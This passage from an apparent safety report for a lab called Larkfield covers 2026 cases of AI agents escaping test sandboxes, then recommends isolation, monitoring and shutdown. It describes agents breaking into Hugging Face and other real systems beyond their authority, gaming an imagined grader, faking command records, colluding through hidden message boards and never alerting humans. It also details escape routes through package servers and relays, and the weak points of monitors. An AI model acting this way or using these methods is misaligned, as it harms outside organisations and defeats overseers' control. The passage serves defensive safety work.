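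Finally, a person could supply whatever step the model can't manage. GPT-5 logged in to the hacked server in 45 runs but never got a copy working there. Someone who knows how to install an open-weight model could have done the rest. Kinniment and colleagues left weight theft out of their definition of autonomous replication for this reason, since a model that can't escape but could keep itself running outside is still dangerous if a thief takes its weights.

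A negative result is most convincing when the model fails at an early step despite good tools, many attempts and training that removes its refusals. Even then, the result applies only to the model and software tested. Larkfield should repeat the test when either improves and count a run that fails at the last step as a near miss.

### Whether an escaped model could keep going

According to Kinniment and colleagues, a model that escaped could survive on its own only if it could make money, for example by freelance work or crime, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when one failed. They worried about what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, since the copies could spend their income on making more copies or training better successors. In 2024, METR went on to describe "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which agents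 acquire resources and evade shutdown.

Hardware is expensive, but not prohibitively so. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two 80-gigabyte H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, eight would cost roughly $14,000 to $23,000 a month. Larkfield's full model needs larger and probably more expensive chips, so each copy would have to earn at least that much to break even, while competing with legally run models. A criminal group could raise that much money, and a model skilled at hacking might too. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour, or up to about $1,400 a month.

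A model that breaks into servers avoids paying rent but has to keep finding new servers. The number of copies holds steady if each makes one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, so a success rate of about 0.4% would be enough to keep the number steady, far below the rates in their tests. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that targets never run out. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and fewer still have unpatched flaws. Because the chips are expensive, their owners may also notice quickly when somebody else is using them.

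Defenders can look for large file transfers, unusual chip use and scans for vulnerable machines. These signs can resemble normal activity, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models. The copies in the 2026 tests also used several transfer methods and set themselves up differently each time, so defenders couldn't find them all by looking for one pattern.

METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. A company controls all of its own machines and can search them, but nobody can do that for copies spread across several countries.

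A large model that escaped today would therefore probably have trouble maintaining many copies of itself, mainly because suitable machines are scarce. This scarcity gives less protection than it appears to, because smaller models are getting better and an escaped model could train one on its own answers. It could also leave its weights behind. In some of the 2026 runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own server, though the researchers had not suggested this. An agent that can continue on a downloaded model only needs to send out its instructions and a plan, which are far too small for a cap on outgoing data to stop.

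## How models left their test environments in 2026

Between April and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted far outside their test environments, and some broke into the systems of real organisations. In every case the model was trying to finish its assigned task, and nobody has reported that any of them copied its own weights. The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It is also the best documented, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

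### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes without internet access. The agents needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a commercial program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to distribute software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch new packages, and it became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes.

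The first attempt that OpenAI describes took place on May 8, in a training run unrelated to hacking. An agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it couldn't open, though OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but it left a file on the server in the process. On May 12, another agent, which lacked a file about proteins, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone could now exchange messages.

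By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with tips from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handled the security response either did not know what that team had seen or did not understand what it meant.

On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

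The agents continued until their traffic crashed the server late on July 4. Responders found the unauthorised administrator account only after the crash. On July 5 and 6 they took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed a credential that all the agents had shared and blocked the flaw behind the takeover. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. But agents could still reach the new server, and it could still reach the internet. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages in folder names.

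### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on July 11 an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials. That afternoon agents ran their first commands on the company's production machines, which serve its customers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production workers (the machines that process datasets), taken full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.

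Hugging Face locked OpenAI's models out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

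OpenAI's next alert, on July 19, concerned a different attack, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on another internal model, and they regained administrator rights using keys that earlier agents had left behind. The alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine that ran Artifactory. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, which connected the two investigations.

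OpenAI caught up with its agents eight days after they entered Hugging Face and 54 days after they first reached the internet. Its first public statement, on July 21, gave preliminary findings (OpenAI, 2026). It described a test in a "highly isolated environment" and didn't mention the events of May and June. The full record shows that the sandbox had leaked for weeks, but someone who had read only that statement would have thought that a sound sandbox had failed once, against a brilliant attack.

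### Unsolvable tasks and an imaginary grader

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July events for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking for these tests.

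In ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Some of the specified flaws can't be exploited, which the test's makers did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

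According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said at first that they were after the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

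The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about what they did. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 60% were mainly seeking information about the grader and roughly 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work closely. But OpenAI's later account agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the right flag because of what they believed about the grader.

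Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). But of 533 agents active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. No agent told a human, and a search of all 1,300 or so transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

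Some of this behaviour came from training. OpenAI reviewed one of the internal model's training runs and found that agents probed their surroundings more as the run went on. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI had also trained this model during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. A leak during training can therefore do lasting damage even if nothing gets out, because a model that earns rewards by using the leak learns to look for others.

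### The layers that failed

| Layer | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access | Keep agents offline | Agents went through the package server, which was online |
| Separation of agents | Make each agent work alone | They all used the same package server |
| Walls of the sandbox | Keep an agent's code off the machine underneath | On July 9 two agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes |
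| Filter on outgoing connections | Stop unapproved traffic | It blocked one of those agents, which then got out through the package server |
| Safeguards on the model | Block hacking | OpenAI had turned them off to measure the model's full ability |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Flag misbehaviour | OpenAI was not running it on these tests |
| Human response | Stop a dangerous run | Staff saw signs in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but testing continued or soon resumed |

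Three of the first four layers failed at the same package server, so by RAND's test of independence, OpenAI had far fewer independent layers than the table lists.

OpenAI has since rebuilt much of this system. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. But on June 27 an alert did reach people who could have stopped the run, and they correctly identified the test that had caused it. Better detection alone would not have changed their response, because they didn't yet think of a misbehaving test as an emergency.

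The records may also be less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked part of the record of their own commands. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript shows a different word. The fakes they found were small experiments, meant for the imaginary grader rather than for human readers. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, since OpenAI supplied them. The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's in advance. Unless OpenAI explains the discrepancy, a transcript alone is weak evidence of what one of these agents did.

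### Whether the weights were in danger

OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to find or copy model weights, but it also doesn't say that the weights were out of their reach. The most worrying moment was July 19, when agents held administrator rights over a research cluster and were reading stored keys. OpenAI reports that it had locked down the weights of the internal model's family by July 23, and that it found one more checkpoint still in use on July 29. It also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, so until then the weights had been in ordinary research storage.

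Wijk and colleagues don't mention weights as a target, but their review could not have ruled them out as one, because OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They worked at OpenAI for six days in all, and the transcripts were so long that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication.

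The agents' weights probably stayed where they were, since the agents were trying to pass a test and a copy of their weights would not have helped. This is fairly weak protection because it depends on the task. If the agents had lacked computing power instead of answers, they might well have had a use for a second copy running somewhere else. The Hugging Face case was a sandbox escape, not self-exfiltration, but the agents had already done much of the hard work that self-exfiltration would need.

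### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

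Each of these Claude models was looking for a flag on a fictional company's network. Each was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but its instructions set no limits on where it could look. None of the models had to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open.

In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its intended target, so it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

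Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed an email address to create an account, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude collected and used to gain further access. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

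In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the test, identified the target as real, and stopped.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment. The warning deserves more weight, because each model saw different clues and the newest one stopped only after it had broken in. The rate of one run in 23,500 is also less comforting than it sounds, because a laboratory that ran 100,000 tests like these would expect about four such runs.

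Anthropic's account is clearer than OpenAI's about the weights. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of these runs, and that the tests ran on separate machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. The separation is more reassuring, because it would have protected the weights even if a model had tried to steal them.

### Mythos Preview and the British tests

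Anthropic had already described an escape in the April 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. A tester told an early version of the model to try to get out of a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way onto the open internet and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, without being asked. The sandbox was separate from the machines that held the weights. Because the tester had told the model to escape, the escape is mainly evidence that it was able to. The posts resemble the later incidents more closely, because the model went beyond its task on the real internet.

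AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes a different kind of failure. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and had arranged for the developers' hacking filters to be off. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all since July 25.

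In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

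Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not a reliable ranking of the two models, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found the messages and acted on them.

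AISI says, correctly, that this was not a sandbox escape and that no agent tried to break out or attack its internal systems. The weights were never in danger. The sandbox worked as AISI had configured it, but the configuration let agents with their filters off contact anyone on the internet. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

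### Causes, goals and detection

| Case | Way out | Goal | Time until detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in a shared server | Passing a hacking test | 8 days from the break-in, 54 from the first internet access | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Internet left open by mistake | Finding a flag | Up to three months or so | Anthropic, by searching old records |
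| Mythos Preview | A break-out on instructions | Escaping and sending a message | None needed | The researcher, from the model's message |
| AISI | Internet access granted on purpose | Solving a hacking challenge | Up to three days | AISI's security team |

The goals are similar, but the escape routes have little in common. Hardening its package server would have fixed the fault behind the OpenAI case, but would have left a laboratory no safer from the faults behind the other two sets of break-ins and attempted attacks.

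Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to stop the unsanctioned actions as they happened. AISI came closest, but it was alerted by a general network alarm that went off because an agent happened to use Tor. A lack of complaints from outsiders also doesn't show that a developer's models stayed inside their test environments. The victims in Anthropic's case hadn't complained because they didn't know what had happened. If Larkfield has never searched its old test records for this kind of behaviour, it doesn't know whether its hacking model has already attacked somebody.

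All four cases, as disclosed, centre on hacking tests, in which people turn off a model's safeguards and tell it to break into systems. That is a good reason not to expect the same rates in everyday use. But the trouble at OpenAI began in ordinary training, with a spreadsheet and a missing file about proteins. Impossible tasks don't explain all the misbehaviour either. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led the agent to think there was no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

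### A failure of alignment or of operations

Anthropic regards its own three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around a model). Its models had orders to attack, no list of forbidden targets and a false assurance that nothing they could reach was real. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so such details are weak evidence that a target is real. On this view, the models followed their instructions under a false belief that people had given them, and the remedy is to set up tests properly.

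OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more of the blame on the models, naming four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission and taking on the goals of other agents. It calls the incident a "warning shot". It also blames the missing safeguards, because in later tests the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That result supports the operational reading, but it also means the models' restraint came largely from safeguards that an intruder, a thief or a careless tester could remove.

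The incident was less unusual than OpenAI's technical report suggests. The report calls it an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. But large sets of tasks often contain broken ones, and developers are deliberately building agents that work for longer and in teams. Anthropic and AISI each reported their own cases within two weeks of OpenAI's first statement.

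The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the story was a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. But Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew about it, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

Anthropic's explanation, that the model held a false belief about where it was, fits its third incident well, because the model stopped when it understood where it was. It fits the second less well, because Mythos 5 saw the danger but dismissed it on weak grounds. It doesn't fit the first, in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and kept going. It also can't explain the Hugging Face incident, in which agents wrote that they had no authority to be there. The question is still open for the British case, because AISI can't yet tell when its agent thought it was dealing with real people.

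Each break-in needed both an open route and a model that would use it, so closing the route or correcting the model's behavior could have prevented it. How a developer classifies the failure still affects what it does next. If the failure is purely operational, closing the route should be enough. OpenAI tried that on July 5 and 6, when it blocked the flaw its agents had used to take over the package server. Within a day of the restart, the agents had found another way out.

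## Isolating, watching and stopping models used inside a company

OpenAI's agents got out again in July because the fix for one flaw had not closed the route through the package server. Larkfield, which is about to run hacking tests on its unreleased model, has to find and close such routes before it starts. It should also assume it has missed one, so it needs a way to notice when a run goes wrong and stop it quickly.

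### Sorting the work by risk

Larkfield can't run everything under the strictest isolation without slowing its research badly. It should sort its work by what the model can do, which safeguards are off and what the agent can reach. Hacking tests without safeguards belong in the strictest class, while a model that only answers questions in text and has no tools needs much less isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule, which applies the strictest controls to all work with Astra or specialised hacking models, and to hacking-related work with any other model.

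Sorting tasks by subject alone would miss a lot, since the trouble at OpenAI began with a spreadsheet. Any capable model that can run code should get strong isolation, even for office tasks. Larkfield should also include tests that partners run on their own machines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company's large effort to harden its systems in the spring of 2026 missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

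A run can also become riskier after it starts. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of engineering at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on its initial assessment. An agent that starts with a text editor and finds a working password an hour later is doing more dangerous work than the work Larkfield approved. Alabi thinks each new ability or tool should prompt a new decision on whether the task should continue.

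### Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. A container is a walled-off group of programs that shares the core of the operating system, called the kernel, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that exploits a kernel flaw can get out of a container and control the real machine. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives it control of only the simulated computer. To get out, it needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the simulation, and that software usually offers fewer ways to attack it than a kernel does.

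OpenAI reports that on July 19 its agents noticed that their host machine had a recently published kernel flaw. They downloaded exploit code, adapted it, escaped from a container that ran the package server and took control of the host. The attack used a known flaw and went through a supporting service, so Larkfield needs to install kernel fixes quickly and isolate its supporting services as well as its agents.

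Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory, which adds up when a laboratory runs thousands of sandboxes. OpenAI now requires them anyway for high-risk or untrusted code. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation, and it uses unreleased models to attack its virtualisation software so that it finds weaknesses first.

A stronger sandbox doesn't block connections that the company allows. The agent that got onto the internet on July 9 had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but it didn't have to break out of that machine because it could reach the package server from inside.

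### Indirect routes to the internet

An agent in a sandbox with "no internet access" may still be able to reach the internet through another machine, because the phrase usually means only that the sandbox itself can't open a connection to an outside address. If a package server fetches files from any address it is given, the agent can use it to read websites and can send data out in its requests. On the network, this looks like the package server's normal work. Security engineers call this technique server-side request forgery.

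Access to a few approved websites can give a model access to the rest of the web. In May, some OpenAI agents were allowed to browse using a controlled service called WebCache. They found Hugging Face passwords that people had accidentally exposed, used one to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site, and sent a Google search through it. Any approved site that runs its users' programs can be used as a relay like this.

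Shared services also connect agents to one another. Wijk and colleagues note that the package server was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents noticed each other's downloads before they exchanged any messages. One agent replaced a trusted test program in the server's store with its own version. The next test to load that program would have run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test did.

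Larkfield should therefore list every service that a sandbox can reach, then everything those services can reach, and continue until the list stops growing. If the list includes the internet, the sandbox is online. The simplest remedy is to install the necessary software beforehand and remove the package server, as OpenAI eventually did in its research sandboxes. A critic quoted by The Stack suggests that agents should ask outside operators for packages, and the operators would then put them in a read-only location. He also proposes a data diode, a hardware device that lets data through in only one direction. A diode would work for delivering software, but an agent's sandbox also has to receive commands from the model and send back results.

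Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only the connection to the model by default. OpenAI still lets high-risk work use a service that supplies cached web content when a task needs it. Using cached content is safer than live browsing, but the service is another shared one that agents could attack.

### Two network layers

OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. Suppose Larkfield does the same but keeps a package server. The inner layer lets an agent contact only that server. The outer layer stops everything in the cluster, including the package server, from connecting to the internet, so staff bring in new packages by another route. An agent that takes over the package server would still have to defeat the outer firewall to reach the internet. At OpenAI in July, taking over the package server's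 fetching function was enough, because the network let that server connect to the internet.

The benefit depends on whether the layers really are independent. The chances per run in this table are invented.

| Protection | Chance that one run gets out | Chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Two layers, where a tenth of the ways through the inner one also defeat the outer one | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
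| Two independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

Ten thousand runs is a realistic number, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its July tests. The table understates the risk when agents can leave each other notes, because one agent's discovery helps all later agents. A shared password, administrator account or software library can mean that the second row applies instead of the third.

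Agents also must not be able to change the network controls. On July 19, agents at OpenAI used stolen cloud credentials to set up new entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Larkfield should therefore keep the passwords and keys for any account that can change its firewalls out of the research cluster.

### Separate credentials for each run

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server. Agents used it to post messages. They also used it to make themselves administrators by exploiting a flaw in how the server renewed logins. Early on July 20, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

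Each Larkfield run should get its own credential, which allows only what the task needs and expires when the run ends. Staff can then tell from the logs which run did what, and cut off one run without disrupting the rest. The key for accessing the model should stay outside the sandbox, as Anthropic asks of its partners. A small relay program can add the key to each request, so an agent that searches its sandbox won't find it.

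Separate credentials would not have prevented all of these problems. The flaw in the renewal system might have been just as exploitable with a credential for a single run. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credential, agents built their second message board with requests that needed no login, according to OpenAI. Larkfield therefore has to make its services refuse anonymous requests. It should also wipe shared storage between runs, since the keys that agents reused on July 19 had been left where anyone on the network could read them.

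### Boundaries and a way to stop

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and networks, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction is still a clear rule, but the statement is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

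Some experimental evidence supports this. Anthropic replayed parts of the case in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, changing what the model saw. When nothing was changed, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that the company's web address had been registered for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those actions were limited to reading data. A firm note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

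Anthropic put several models through simulated hacking tests that could only be solved by breaking the stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The rates in real use are probably lower, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models wrote that the situation seemed fake. Still, Larkfield can't rely on a written limit when a task gives the model a strong reason to cross it.

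It should therefore check that each task has a solution, because broken tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as faulty set-ups and rewards for cheating.

The model also needs a working way to give up. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally knocked its target offline, which made its task impossible. It tried eight times to end the test, but the command didn't work because of a mistake in the test software. It later broke into a machine that belonged to somebody else. Larkfield should test the command for giving up before every set of runs, and a model should not lose reward for using it properly.

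### Testing the seal

A configuration file shows what engineers meant to block, but the sandbox may not block all of it. To test for leaks, Larkfield can set up its own outside server and check whether anything sent from the sandbox arrives there, trying first a direct connection and then every service the sandbox can reach.

A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that containment works. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet, having made many more attempts and tried methods that nobody had thought to block.

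Anthropic asks partners to test a sandbox by having the model study its configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, with internet access turned off and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic recommends a long search, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and those runs might find a way out that a brief search would miss.

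A model that holds back while searching its sandbox for weaknesses could make a weak sandbox look strong, so engineers should also test the sandbox themselves. They should repeat the checks whenever the model, the software or the network changes. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems, partly because a series of harmless-looking changes can together open a gap that none would open alone.

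### Watching a run

Monitoring is meant to shorten the time between an agent's first misstep and someone stopping it. Some monitors review records afterwards, while others check an action before it happens and can block it. Anthropic has built one of the latter, which looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In replays, it reliably caught behaviour like that seen in Anthropic's incidents.

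OpenAI monitors its models in several stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use.

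Monitoring can miss misbehavior when it samples only a small share of a model's traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report gave sampling rates for internal traffic that ranged from 100% of some agents' reasoning to 0.02% of the traffic that fit no other category. The rate for one category of tool use was 0.2%. If an agent misbehaved in 50 requests in that category, and the system sampled each request independently, the chance of checking at least one of them would be only about 10%. At 25%, the rate for some coding agents, the system would almost certainly check at least one.

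Some internal AI use was not monitored. In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented this. At the end of August, it said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

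Monitors can also misjudge what they examine. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. But in the Mythos 5 case, the reasoning misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor flagged about half. In another of the incidents, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm it had done. Larkfield should check actions both with and without the reasoning.

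A model's reasoning may also become less informative if training rewards the model for how that reasoning looks. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally done this, and changed its systems to make it less likely. For a similar reason, it modified the blocking monitor it uses during training to give the model less incentive to learn to evade the monitor.

### Alerts and emergency shutdown

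On June 27, people at OpenAI who could have stopped the test received an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI has since made pausing the default for the most serious alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

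Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt much of the July attack, since the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters. It would have been too slow to prevent some of the damage. On July 11, agents had Hugging Face's internal credentials on their message board 29 minutes after uploading the malicious file that exposed them. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe cases. Larkfield should have fully automatic shutdown from the start for its hacking tests, because wrongly stopping a test does little harm compared with a break-in.

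Stopping a model everywhere is harder than stopping one test. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20, but did not stop all training and use of the model behind most of the attack until July 25. It found another checkpoint of the same model family still running on July 29. A company needs a current list of where each version of a model is running and a command that stops them all.

Larkfield can rehearse with a harmless agent that simulates an escape. Someone triggers the alert at night, and the staff on duty have to stop every run of the model, cut its network connections, cancel its credentials and save the logs. The exercise ends when an independent check finds no copy still running. The exercise should include a call to an outside company, because stopping the model doesn't remove programs it has left elsewhere. At Hugging Face, agents installed a program that checked for new commands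 every five seconds.

The person on call needs clear authority to stop a run without asking its owner. Restarting it should require someone else's approval and an explanation of how the agent got out. OpenAI's new response plan sets out who can make each decision.

### The repairs and the evidence for them

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests |
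| Network | Two separate layers, fewer shared services | Outgoing traffic blocked by default on its clusters, partner tests offline by default |
| Monitoring | Reasoning and actions, in several stages | Real-time blocking of escape attempts, wider review of records |
| Response | Notice within 30 minutes, then a pause if staff can't clear a serious alert in another 30 | The monitor ends the task and alerts a person |

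Some of these changes began before July or had other causes. Anthropic had started its wider security effort in April. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since it had also found that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In experiments, it also found that the instructions and software from its Codex coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-bounds infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. Both results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned repairs, so their review doesn't confirm either figure.

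The monitoring estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review of past runs, so it knew what to look for. The 1% figure is also relative. If half of 10,000 agents would otherwise have attacked something, a reduction to 1% of that rate would still leave 50 agents attacking.

### What isolation costs

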